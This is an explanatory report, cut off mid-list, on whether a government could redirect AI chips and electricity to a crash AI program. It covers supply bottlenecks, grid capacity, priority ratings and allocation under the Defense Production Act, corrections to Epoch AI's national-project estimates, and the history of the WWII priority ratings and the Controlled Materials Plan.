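# Could a state redirect electricity and chips to a crash AI program?

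## What a crash AI program would need, and how a state can direct resources

A crash AI program is a government-led effort to concentrate computing power for artificial intelligence much faster than companies would on their own. Developers use this computing power, or compute, to train and run AI models. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style initiative for AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright echoed the call in July 2025, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had already predicted, in Situational Awareness' *The Project*, that the American government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028.

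Proposals for a crash AI program usually start from money. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a program with the same share of national output as the Apollo moon program at its peak would spend about $244 billion a year. But money alone does not free up chips that other buyers have already reserved, or bring more electricity to places where the power lines are full. A government, unlike a rich company, can order suppliers to serve it first. How much that helps depends on the goods it needs.

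### From wafer to working cluster

An AI accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. An accelerator starts as a silicon disc, called a wafer, in a chip factory, called a fab. Machines print circuits onto the wafer layer by layer, then cut it into logic dies, the parts that do the calculating. The Taiwanese company TSMC controls approximately 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication, according to the research group Epoch AI.

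A logic die can work only as fast as data reaches it. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, supplies data at the necessary speed. Three firms make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the memory stacks and the logic die on a thin layer of silicon wiring to make a finished accelerator. TSMC dominates this step too.

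The three inputs are not equally scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment took most of the remaining logic dies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory has limited it since. A program designed around packaging in 2024 would therefore have targeted the wrong bottleneck a year later. All three memory makers are effectively sold out, and the shortage is likely to last through 2027. Logic may become the next bottleneck as newer accelerators move to the same production lines that other advanced chips use.

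Finished accelerators go into servers, and servers into racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so the building needs pipes that bring liquid coolant to metal plates on the chips. A state that commandeered ordinary data centers might get enough floor space, but probably not the cooling or the wiring that each rack needs.

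A cluster is a large group of accelerators wired together to work on one task. The building that houses it gets its electricity from the grid, from a power plant on the site, or from both. Grid power comes through a substation, where large transformers lower the voltage. Before a big new user can draw on the grid, it must go through interconnection, the process of studying, approving and physically connecting the new load. Epoch AI estimated that one such site, OpenAI's Stargate in Abilene, Texas, costs $32 billion and takes a few thousand construction workers around two years to build.

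Most advanced logic chips and packaging come from Taiwan, most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea, and the machines that print the finest circuits come from ASML, a Dutch company. Most of the data centers are in the United States, which has more of the large AI sites tracked by Epoch AI than any other country, including 15 in Texas. The US government could therefore give binding orders about servers, buildings and power plants, but it would mostly have to buy or bargain for chips, memory and chipmaking machines.

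### Power, energy and the peak hour

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity at a given moment, and energy is the total it uses over time. A kettle that draws 2 kilowatts for three minutes uses a tenth of a kilowatt-hour. A thousand kilowatts make a megawatt, and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt. Engineers measure data centers by power because the chips run around the clock and need a constant supply. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculates that a 100-megawatt site needs about as much power as 75,000 homes. A one-gigawatt site needs as much as Seattle uses on average.

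The main difficulty is supplying enough electricity when demand peaks. Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, an average of about 1 gigawatt. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026) puts the city's peak demand at about 1.7 gigawatts. Because the grid can store little electricity, the plants and lines that serve the city must be large enough for the peak, and much of their capacity is unused in an ordinary hour. A new 0.7-gigawatt data center could therefore run in an average hour but would overload the system when demand peaks.

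The same gap exists for the whole country. American power plants generated about 4,429 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and had a combined capacity of about 1,281 gigawatts at the end of the year, according to the US Energy Information Administration's page *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that generation averages about 506 gigawatts, or 40% of capacity. A government could not claim all of the other 60%, because wind and solar plants generate only when the weather allows, and many gas and oil plants are meant to run for only a few hours on the hottest and coldest days.

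Some of the grid's spare capacity is usable, however, if data centers accept curtailment, a temporary cut in their supply, when demand peaks. Ostrovsky reports that data centers could free 76 gigawatts of capacity on the American grid by cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%, all of it at peak times. By comparison, AI compute drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026. A crash program is therefore likely to be limited first by supply during a few hundred hours of the year and at particular places on the grid, rather than by the yearly total.

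That holds for a large country. Epoch AI estimates that thirty gigawatts would be about 5% of average electricity generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but about 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in Britain. For now, only the United States and China could attempt a crash program at that scale alone.

### Five tools

Governments have five main ways to steer goods toward a purpose they have chosen. A town with a single bakery shows how they differ.

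Under current American rules, the government can put a priority rating on an order, which makes it a rated order. If a supplier cannot otherwise meet the delivery date, it must put the rated order ahead of unrated ones, even if that means taking goods from another customer's order that are already "being processed or ready for delivery" (*Preferential scheduling*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). During the Covid-19 pandemic, the American health department added a rating to an order it had already placed for respirator masks, and the company had to fill it ahead of unrated customers' orders.

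Suppose flour is short, and the mayor decides how many sacks the baker, the school kitchen and the noodle shop may each have. This is allocation, a government decision on how much of a scarce good each user may get. It reaches further than a rating because it binds users who have no government order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* allows American officials to use it only when ratings cannot meet the need or would themselves cause severe and prolonged disruption.

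A directive is an instruction to a named firm to make or deliver a particular thing at a particular time. For example, a mayor tells a baker to stop making cakes and deliver 500 loaves to the hospital by Friday. American rules treat directives as one type of allocation order.

Requisition means the state takes property, whether or not the owner agrees, and pays compensation. Congress included this power in the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the President prioritize, allocate and subsidize production for national defense. Levin (2025) told a House committee that Congress let that power lapse on June 30, 1953.

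Finally, a state can pay to expand capacity through subsidies, loans, loan guarantees or commitments to buy, which can give producers the confidence to invest. American agencies made 222 such investments, worth about $3.2 billion, between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to *Defense Production Act*, a 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Private buyers do the same when they are desperate enough. Epoch AI cites reports that large customers have offered to finance new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines.

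Paid expansion is the only one of the five that aims directly at increasing production. If the baker can bake 400 loaves a night and the hospital's rated order is for 100, the town still has 400 loaves, but the other customers get 300 instead of 400. Their delay or loss is called displacement. If the mayor then rates the orders of the school, the police station and the town hall, until the rated orders come to 450 loaves, the baker can no longer use the ratings to decide whom to serve first. This is called priorities inflation. A mild case occurred in 2020, when more than ten companies with rated orders were trying at the same time to buy meltblown fabric, a material for masks and ventilators. GAO points out that a rating does not guarantee delivery on a given date.

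A rating can raise output indirectly by getting idle equipment running. If the baker's second oven stands idle for want of a heating element, a rated order for the element gets the oven running. Industry representatives told GAO that ratings help companies get materials with long lead times (the time between ordering a good and receiving it) sooner from their suppliers. Whether this matters for AI depends on how often expensive equipment sits waiting for something cheaper. A rating could help a hall full of accelerators that lacks a transformer, but not a memory factory that already runs day and night.

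### Existing stock, current output and new capacity

A state that wants compute quickly can get it from three sources, and the answer to almost every question about a crash program depends on which source it uses.

A state can take over data centers that are already running. Analysts compare stocks of different chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing speed. Customers around the world had received roughly 15 million H100 equivalents by late 2025, and 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The group's database has since grown to 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment alone; cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%. Since these sites already have chips and electricity, the state would only have to change who uses them, which could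 take weeks if the owners cooperated. This would not increase the world's total compute, so the program's computing time would come from other users. The 13 sites also held only about 15% of the world's stock, so a program that wanted most of the world's accelerators for one training run would have to link many locations or move the hardware.

The state can also divert the coming quarters' output of chips and equipment. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100 equivalents. That is about 13% of what the whole world had a year earlier. While production grows this fast, control of deliveries soon matters more than control of the chips already installed. Logic dies are made roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before, so a decision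 to give AI more wafers would take about four months to yield more finished chips, and only if enough memory and packaging were available. Finished chips could be redirected at once, but they would need a building with cooling and power when they arrived.

The state must build everything else, including fabs, memory lines, data centers, substations, and power plants. New construction is the only source without an obvious limit, but it is by far the slowest. Several companies are working on OpenAI's Stargate project with ample money. It is on course to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were running in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

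The same division applies to electricity. A government can cut off current users, claim the turbines and transformers that factories will finish this year, or build new plants and lines. Directives and requisition suit what already exists, ratings and allocation act mainly on current output, and paid expansion is for new capacity. A rating may also help with new capacity by moving a builder up the queue for equipment. Some projects fall between these categories, such as a half-finished data center that lacks only its transformers, which diverted equipment could complete within months.

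### The question in testable form

"Could a state do it?" is too vague to answer. A more useful question specifies how many H100 equivalents would run under the program's control and with how many gigawatts, how many months after the decision they would be running, and which users would go without chips or electricity in the meantime and for how long.

The baseline for a crash program is what companies would build anyway. According to Ostrovsky, the power that data centers require has been roughly doubling every year. A program that doubled the country's AI compute in twelve months would therefore have added little, unless it also concentrated compute that would otherwise have been divided among competitors. A government could manage that concentration without adding more compute than companies would have. Anyone who claims that Washington could put, for instance, 5 million H100 equivalents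 on a single project within a year should be able to name the sites, the quarters of chip deliveries and the power supply that would make up the total, and the customers who would lose that capacity.

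## What calculations say about the size of a national program

In July 2025 Arden Berg and Anson Ho estimated for Epoch AI that an American national project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, using 27 million H100 equivalents that would need 7.4 gigawatts. Developers measure the size of a training run by its number of operations, each a single multiplication or addition. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ would be about 10,000 times as large as the one that produced OpenAI's GPT-4, and about 500 times as large as the largest known in July 2025.

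Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support and asked whether chips or electricity would limit the project. They did not work out which customers would go without chips or electricity.

### From dollars to operations

At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American output, which would be about $122 billion a year today. Berg and Ho used Apollo's share, which was twice as large, and assumed the project would spend $244 billion a year for three years. They also assumed that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, so three years of spending would buy as much computing as 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years at first-year prices.

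| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| $244 billion × 3.99 | $974 billion |
| Share that goes to hardware (× 0.8) | $779 billion |
| 16-bit operations per second, at 2.2 × 10¹⁰ per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² |
| 8-bit operations per second (× 2) | 3.4 × 10²² |
| Operations in 100 days (× 8.64 million seconds) | 3.0 × 10²⁹ |
| Utilization (× 0.4) | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or from each other.

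An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so the money in the table buys roughly 17 million H100 equivalents. That comes to $56,000 each in the first year with all costs included, which looks about right. By Epoch AI's figures, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100 equivalents for $35 billion, or $50,000 each. The timing is less realistic, because a 100-day run that ends on December 31, 2027 has to start in late September. If chips take three months to install, those that arrive after June miss the run. Losing them would reduce the computing speed by about a fifth and leave a run of about 0.9 × 10²⁹ operations.

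The figure of 27 million H100 equivalents comes from a different calculation, in which Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales. American users already had hardware worth about $99 billion after depreciation, and on trend they would buy about $230 billion more each year. A government that took control of all this hardware would have 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. At 40% utilization, these would perform 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, close to the headline figure. (The article also gives 3 × 10²⁹ for the same chips, which would require about 64% utilization.) The headline figure therefore depends on the government combining chips that companies were going to buy anyway.

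### Why 7.4 gigawatts is too low

Berg and Ho started from a server with eight H100s, which draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Adding 10% for cooling and other overhead brings that to about 1,400 watts, so 27 million actual H100s would need 38 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, and an assumed gain of 40% a year lowers the requirement to about 18.5 gigawatts. Berg and Ho then multiplied by the utilization factor of 0.4 to get 7.4 gigawatts.

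The 40% utilization factor applies to the count of operations but not to the estimate of power demand. A chip that achieves 40% of its peak arithmetic still powers its memory and network links while it waits, so its electricity use falls much less than its output. The grid connection must also cover the highest draw, not the average. Chips seldom run at their full rated power, which justifies some reduction, but even an average of three quarters of rated power would leave a demand of 14 gigawatts.

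Data on real chips support the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so an H100, rated at 700 watts, needs the same 1,400 watts as above. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the demand of 15 million H100 equivalents at over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. At that rate, 27 million would need 18 gigawatts, while 7.4 gigawatts would provide only 274 watts each.

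The correction undermines much of the argument that there would be enough electricity. Berg and Ho pointed out that companies planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, which is more than enough for 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5. They also proposed adding power from nearby plants to the sites at Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania. They took the Defense Production Act to allow requisition, but that authority lapsed in 1953. Bringing Abilene up to 7.4 gigawatts would take under 3% of Texas's generating capacity, and doing the same at Homer City would take 6% of Pennsylvania's. For 18.5 gigawatts, the shares rise to about 10% and 29%.

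The difficulty is getting 18.5 gigawatts to one place by a fixed date, not paying for it. Berg and Ho priced 7.4 gigawatts of power plants at about $8 billion, so 18.5 gigawatts would cost about $20 billion, less than a tenth of one year's budget.

### One site or many

Berg and Ho assumed the whole run would take place at a single site because that is the hardest case for the power supply. Without the 10% overhead, the corrected estimate is 16.8 gigawatts. That is about 18 times the 946 megawatts for computing equipment at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in operation in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. It is also more than the combined 15.7 gigawatts at all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database.

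Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, from 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024. At that pace, a single site would reach 27 million around the middle of 2029, a year and a half after Berg and Ho's date. A government might put up buildings and install servers faster than the trend, since xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months when 16 months was considered very fast. But power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. A training run of this size in 2027 would therefore have to be spread over many sites, which would make it easier to find enough power, though the training would be harder to coordinate.

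### Apollo money is no longer enough

*Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Goldman, April 2026) puts the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at more than $130 billion in one quarter. The Manhattan Project's peak share of output would come to $122 billion for a full year. By October the companies had raised their plans. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) lists about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together that is as much as $740 billion, three times the Apollo figure.

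Some of that money goes to projects abroad or to things other than AI. Even so, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all AI capital spending on course for nearly $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American output. A program with Apollo's budget would have been enormous compared with the AI industry of 2023, but in 2026 it would be one of several large customers.

A national program would spend far more than any one developer. Anthropic's compute bill reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. These sums are mostly rent, which spreads the price of a chip over several years. A program that bought its chips outright would therefore have a smaller lead in compute in its first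 year than the spending totals suggest.

Public money would matter more if private money ran short. The news site Silicon Canals cites an estimate that Meta's 2026 capital spending would equal 54% of its revenue, and Microsoft's 47%. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of five large companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If investors lost confidence, a government with $244 billion could keep construction going. While investors remain willing to lend, the government would spend much of its money bidding against companies for the same chips.

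### What pooling existing compute would give

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were operating if installation takes one quarter. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were operating.

The companies that develop the most advanced models use less computing power than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

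The table compares possible pools of compute with OpenAI's, since OpenAI probably had the most. The last column shows how long OpenAI would have taken to reach each pool's size by itself at its recent growth rate of fourfold a year.

| Pool at the end of 2025 | Million H100 equivalents | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything Google owns | 4 | 2.3 | 7 months |
| Compute used by the five labs | 6.1 | 3.5 | 11 months |
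| Everything running in the United States | 11.5 | 6.6 | 16 months |
| Everything running in the world | 16 | 9.2 | 19 months |

The American row uses the finding in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Berg and Ho expected consolidation to multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. Their estimates agree well with the middle rows.

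These are upper limits, because most of the machines are busy. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve its products. If the other labs divided theirs the same way, a government that left the products running would get about 3 million H100 equivalents from the five labs together, not 6.1 million. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which also serves outside customers.

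Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Having so few owners would simplify negotiations, but each company has contracts with many tenants, and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, American companies also commonly build data centers abroad.

Cumulative sales of AI chips rose by about 4 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions grow about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues, about 49 million will have been sold by the end of 2026 and about 39 million will be operating, about 28 million of them in the United States. This is a rough projection from rounded figures and could easily be off by 25 percent. But it suggests that by the end of 2026 the United States will have about as many chips running as Berg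 and Ho expected a national project to control a year later, though they will belong to many owners.

By the end of 2027, the same 27 million would be a much smaller share of the total. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects a world stock of 100 million H100 equivalents by then. To stay ahead, a program would also need new deliveries. Even if it took all of them, its growth would be limited by world production, which is expanding more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic have been.

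### War, prices and steps that take time

Berg and Ho listed reasons to doubt their own result. One is that a war over Taiwan might prompt a government to start such a project and also leave Nvidia unable to deliver the chips. Most of the program's chips would then have to come from existing stock. In October 2026 Daniel Carey estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such a war might therefore leave America ahead of China but still far short of 27 million H100 equivalents.

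The calculations also leave out the effect of the program's own demand on prices. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI considers the expansion of Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. If the program raised hardware prices as much, each dollar would buy 23% less, which would cancel about a year of the improvement assumed in the spending formula. Priority ratings would let the program get hardware without outbidding other buyers, whose orders would be delayed instead.

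The remaining caveat is that some steps must happen in sequence. Before attempting a training run hundreds of times larger than earlier ones, developers run scaling experiments and trial runs to find out what breaks, and each result shapes the next attempt. GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than OpenAI expected, and Berg and Ho suspect that such steps were part of the reason. More chips would let a program test more variants at once, but a long trial run would still take a long time.

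### Will a state try?

Aschenbrenner expected the government to act because of what AI could do, not because companies would run out of money. In his 2024 essay in Situational Awareness, he compared this shift to March 2020, when Covid-19 moved Congress from inaction to trillions of dollars of spending within weeks. He thought a frightening demonstration, such as AI helping novices make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies in American labs could have the same effect. He expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" and work with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, rather than be nationalized outright. Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

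Companies are already close to spending a trillion dollars a year without Congress. This weakens the financial case for a state project but doesn't affect Aschenbrenner's main reasons for one, which are security against theft and a public chain of command.

Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepted for the sake of argument that investment would grow enormously and produce machines that could do all mental work and would be essential to military power. He argued that a government takeover still does not follow, because electricity, steel and computing were also essential to armies and no government built them through a Manhattan Project. One reply is that those technologies had no single difficult step that a state could deny to its rivals. Uranium enrichment was such a step for the bomb, and a cluster costing $100 billion or more might be one for AI.

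That reply gives a government a reason to control large clusters, but the government could do so without running a crash program. For example, it could offer a company help against hackers in return for a say in the company's decisions. The precedents support Tabarrok's view of the form a state's role would take, but Aschenbrenner may still be right that the state will want a role.

### Many agents instead of one large run

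All the estimates above measure success by one enormous training run, but developers use most of their compute for other things. Half of OpenAI's compute served its products in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A growing share now goes to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

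If a state wanted to run experiments and agents instead of one large training run, it would largely avoid the need for a single site. In the 100 days that one run of 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations would take, the same 27 million H100 equivalents could complete about 470 runs the size of the one behind xAI's Grok 3, each of which would fit in a site that exists today. The program could use the 99 existing sites and start with whatever it had on the first day. A single lab would also avoid repeating experiments that its rivals had already done, a gain that chip counts don't include.

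H100 equivalents are a poorer measure of the capacity to run a model for many users or agents, because they count only arithmetic speed. That work also depends on how fast chips can read memory and exchange data with one another. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as ordinary compute, which rose 2.6-fold. Newer chips are much better at this work than their H100 rating suggests. A government that pooled the installed stock would get many older chips, so to run agents it would do better to claim a few quarters of new deliveries.

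Using agents would also put the program in competition with paying customers for chips. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so the program would find few idle chips to take.

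## How priority ratings failed in 1941 and 1942, and what the Controlled Materials Plan changed

A crash AI program that found few idle chips would have to move ahead of other buyers. During the Second World War, the American government ranked buyers this way across most of the country's industry. It began with priority ratings, which broke down within two years. The Production Requirements Plan followed in the summer of 1942 and soon gave way to the Controlled Materials Plan, which ran until the end of the war. Historians long credited this last plan with the great increase in American weapons output, but the monthly figures suggest it played a smaller role.

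### Why nearly everything became A-1

The government began to give special military orders priority in the summer of 1940. It rated orders A, B or C, with ten steps in each rating. A manufacturer had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order, and any A order before any B order.

Officials had little reason to choose a low rating. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, point out that an official who gave every contract an A-1 could not be at fault if a project ran late. Ratings also spread between orders, because a prime contractor, the company that held the government's contract, could rate its orders to subcontractors and usually chose the highest rating. *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the war administration, describes these ratings as "extensible". A contractor with an A order could apply the rating to any material he thought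 he needed, so the rating for one tank could extend to its steel, valves and wiring.

By November 1941 so many orders were rated A-1 that officials split the grade into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j. Later they added AA and AAA above them.

President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 and delegated his powers over industry, raw materials and priorities to its chairman, Donald Nelson. Nelson left weapons buying to the armed services. He kept the priority ratings because he feared that a new system would cause delay. He also let the Army-Navy Munitions Board rate all military orders, so the services decided how urgent their own orders were. Other manufacturers had to apply for ratings, and in June 1942 as many as 130,000 applications a week reached Washington.

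### One mill with too many top-rated orders

Priorities inflation happens because a rating does not limit how much anyone may order. Suppose a mill can roll 1,000 tons of steel plate a month, and officials start with A-1 as the top rating.

| Month | Tons ordered at the top grade | Tons ordered at lower grades | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 300 | 900 | All top-grade orders ship, and other buyers share 700 tons |
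| April | 900 | 600 | All top-grade orders ship, and other buyers share 100 tons |
| July | 1,600 | 200 | The mill can ship only 1,000 of the 1,600 top-grade tons |
| August, with a new grade above A-1 | 300 | 1,500 | The ratings work again |
| November | 1,400 | 500 | The new grade fails too |

In July the mill needs another rule for choosing which orders to fill first. Under the American system, a manufacturer with too many orders of the same priority rating had to fill them in the order they arrived, according to *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the official history. The Navy might therefore get electrical equipment for ships that would not be launched for another year, while the Army waited for something it needed at once.

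This rule rewarded buyers who ordered early, and because the ratings had no end date, an early order kept its place. Reviewers found that some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines. In September 1942 a staff study for the War Production Board blamed such unbalanced stocks largely on reliance on ratings and on the early assumption that there would be enough material for everyone.

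Ratings also did not ensure that a factory's materials would arrive together. A plant with a top rating might receive its steel, then have to leave it in the yard while waiting for copper or valves. In the summer and fall of 1942, scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, stopped briefly because materials had run out.

If a crash AI program alone held the top rating, it would start in the same position as the January buyers. The atomic bomb project had to get its own rating in the wartime system. Trouble would begin when other users of chips and electrical equipment, such as weapons makers or power companies, persuaded officials that they deserved the same rating. The program would also speed up the inflation of ratings if it passed its own rating down to every builder and parts supplier.

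### More orders than the economy could fill

Better ratings could not have solved the whole problem, because the armed services had ordered more than the country could make. Congress appropriated almost $100 billion for the war within six months of Pearl Harbor. The services and other agencies placed over $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942, more than the economy had produced in any earlier year. The orders included $12.6 billion for new industrial plant. Some of the new factories never got enough workers or materials, and locomotive plants switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more.

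The War Production Board had a Planning Committee to foresee such trouble. The economist Robert Nathan chaired it, and Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, led its analysis of the war program. The committee's economists translated the military program into dollars, raw materials and workers and compared the result with what the country could produce. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) records the proceedings. At the first meeting, in February 1942, Nathan presented an estimate that the country could produce about $40 billion of munitions and war construction that year. By then the goals had risen from $35 billion in December to $47 billion, and Nelson had decided to aim for the higher figure.

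*Full Tide of War* gives a wider gap, with the services' programs at about $60 billion for 1942. Industry eventually beat the economists' $40 billion estimate by about 10%, so on these figures the programs were too high by more than a third.

The dispute over production goals peaked in the fall of 1942. The War Production Board agreed that high goals encouraged everyone to produce as much as possible, but argued that impossible goals led to too much of some weapons and too little of others, and justified factories the country did not need. General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization, conceded that the 1942 goals would probably be met three months late, but pointed out that revising them would force the Army to recalculate its supply program.

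On October 6 Nathan gave the Board an analysis of the 1943 programs, which totaled $115 billion, and called them impossible. Two days later Kuznets proposed cutting the 1943 goal from $97 billion to $75 billion. The $115 billion and $97 billion totals probably differ because they cover different kinds of spending. Kuznets expected that aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies might keep their $49 billion. All other programs would then have to fall by 46%, from $48 billion to $26 billion, although the total would fall by only 23%.

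The same arithmetic would apply to a scarce chip component. Suppose protected buyers already receive half of the supply and a crash AI program takes another fifth of it. The unprotected buyers' share then falls from 50% to 30%, so they lose two fifths of what they were getting.

Kuznets suggested that the services could avoid a formal cut by adopting production schedules that assumed a three-month delay. He thought this would meet less opposition and work just as well. The Army's supply program for 1942 had already fallen from $62 billion in February to $40 billion in September, and in November the Army reduced it to $31 billion, about what industry delivered that year. Nathan and Kuznets were therefore right that the goals were too high, though much of the reduction came before the October meeting.

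### The Production Requirements Plan

The War Production Board's first replacement for ratings worked plant by plant. Under the Production Requirements Plan, each manufacturer told the Board what it was making, what ratings its orders had, how much of each scarce material it had in stock, and how much it would need in the coming months. The Board added up the requests, compared them with the expected supply, and set a share for each program. It then told every plant how much of each material it could buy over the next three months. If copper was short, officials could also reduce a plant's steel so that it would not receive steel it could not use.

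A few manufacturers used the plan voluntarily from December 1941, and in June 1942 the Board made it compulsory. The two parts of the official history disagree about whom it covered. *Defensive War* reports that it covered about 30,000 plants in the metal industries from the third quarter, while *Full Tide of War* reports about 10,000 larger war contractors from October.

Critics in the Board and the Army thought the plan was too complicated to run from Washington. Firms that made parts seldom knew which weapons the parts would end up in. Officials based allotments on existing orders, which would make it harder to change the war program or add new contracts. A factory that made an essential part for a bombsight could have to close because it had failed to file its form. Supporters replied that industry would learn the system within a few quarters, that new contracts would bring new allotments,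 and that the Board would keep a reserve for emergencies and mistakes.

The plan did not last long enough to settle the argument. Landon-Lane and Rockoff report that Novick, Anshen and Truppner, in a 1949 history, blamed its difficulties on too few staff, too little preparation and opposition inside the Board. The Army may also have opposed it because it would have replaced the ratings that the Army-Navy Munitions Board controlled. The forms did reveal large excess stocks, which suggests that better information was useful even when the rest of the plan was not working.

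A plant-by-plant plan would need far fewer forms for AI chips than for wartime metals, but American officials could not impose it on the foreign firms that make most of the chips. Many firms supply transformers, cooling equipment and building materials to many kinds of buyers, so officials would again face the paperwork problems of 1942 with those goods.

### The Controlled Materials Plan, step by step

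In September 1942 Nelson brought in Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had chaired the Army-Navy Munitions Board. Several groups had already proposed replacements for the existing system. War Production Board officials who had visited Britain recommended the British method of allocating steel. A group of automotive engineers wanted to give each prime contractor warrants for the materials and parts its contracts required. The services wanted to receive a fixed percentage of each material and distribute it themselves. Eberstadt met with these groups and British advisers behind locked doors and produced a compromise, which the War Production Board announced on November 2, 1942.

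The Controlled Materials Plan covered only three metals: steel, copper and aluminum. Officials expected that an agency with less metal would have to reduce its programs, and would then need fewer workers and other materials too. Seven claimant agencies competed for the metal. They were the War Department, the Navy, the Maritime Commission (which built merchant ships), the Aircraft Scheduling Unit, the Office of Lend-Lease Administration (which supplied allies), the Board of Economic Warfare and the Office of Civilian Supplies. The system worked in quarterly rounds:

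1. Subcontractors told the companies above them how much of each metal went into one unit of their product. Prime contractors added their own needs and sent the totals to the agency that had ordered the weapons.
2. Each claimant agency combined these figures into a request to the War Production Board.
3. The Board estimated how much metal the mills would supply, and its Requirements Committee divided this among the agencies.
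4. Each agency reduced its programs to fit its share, then divided the share among its prime contractors. Every allotment had a number that identified the program and the month, and the number served as a ration ticket.
5. Prime contractors kept what they needed for themselves and passed the rest to subcontractors. The numbers moved down the chain with the orders until they reached the mills.
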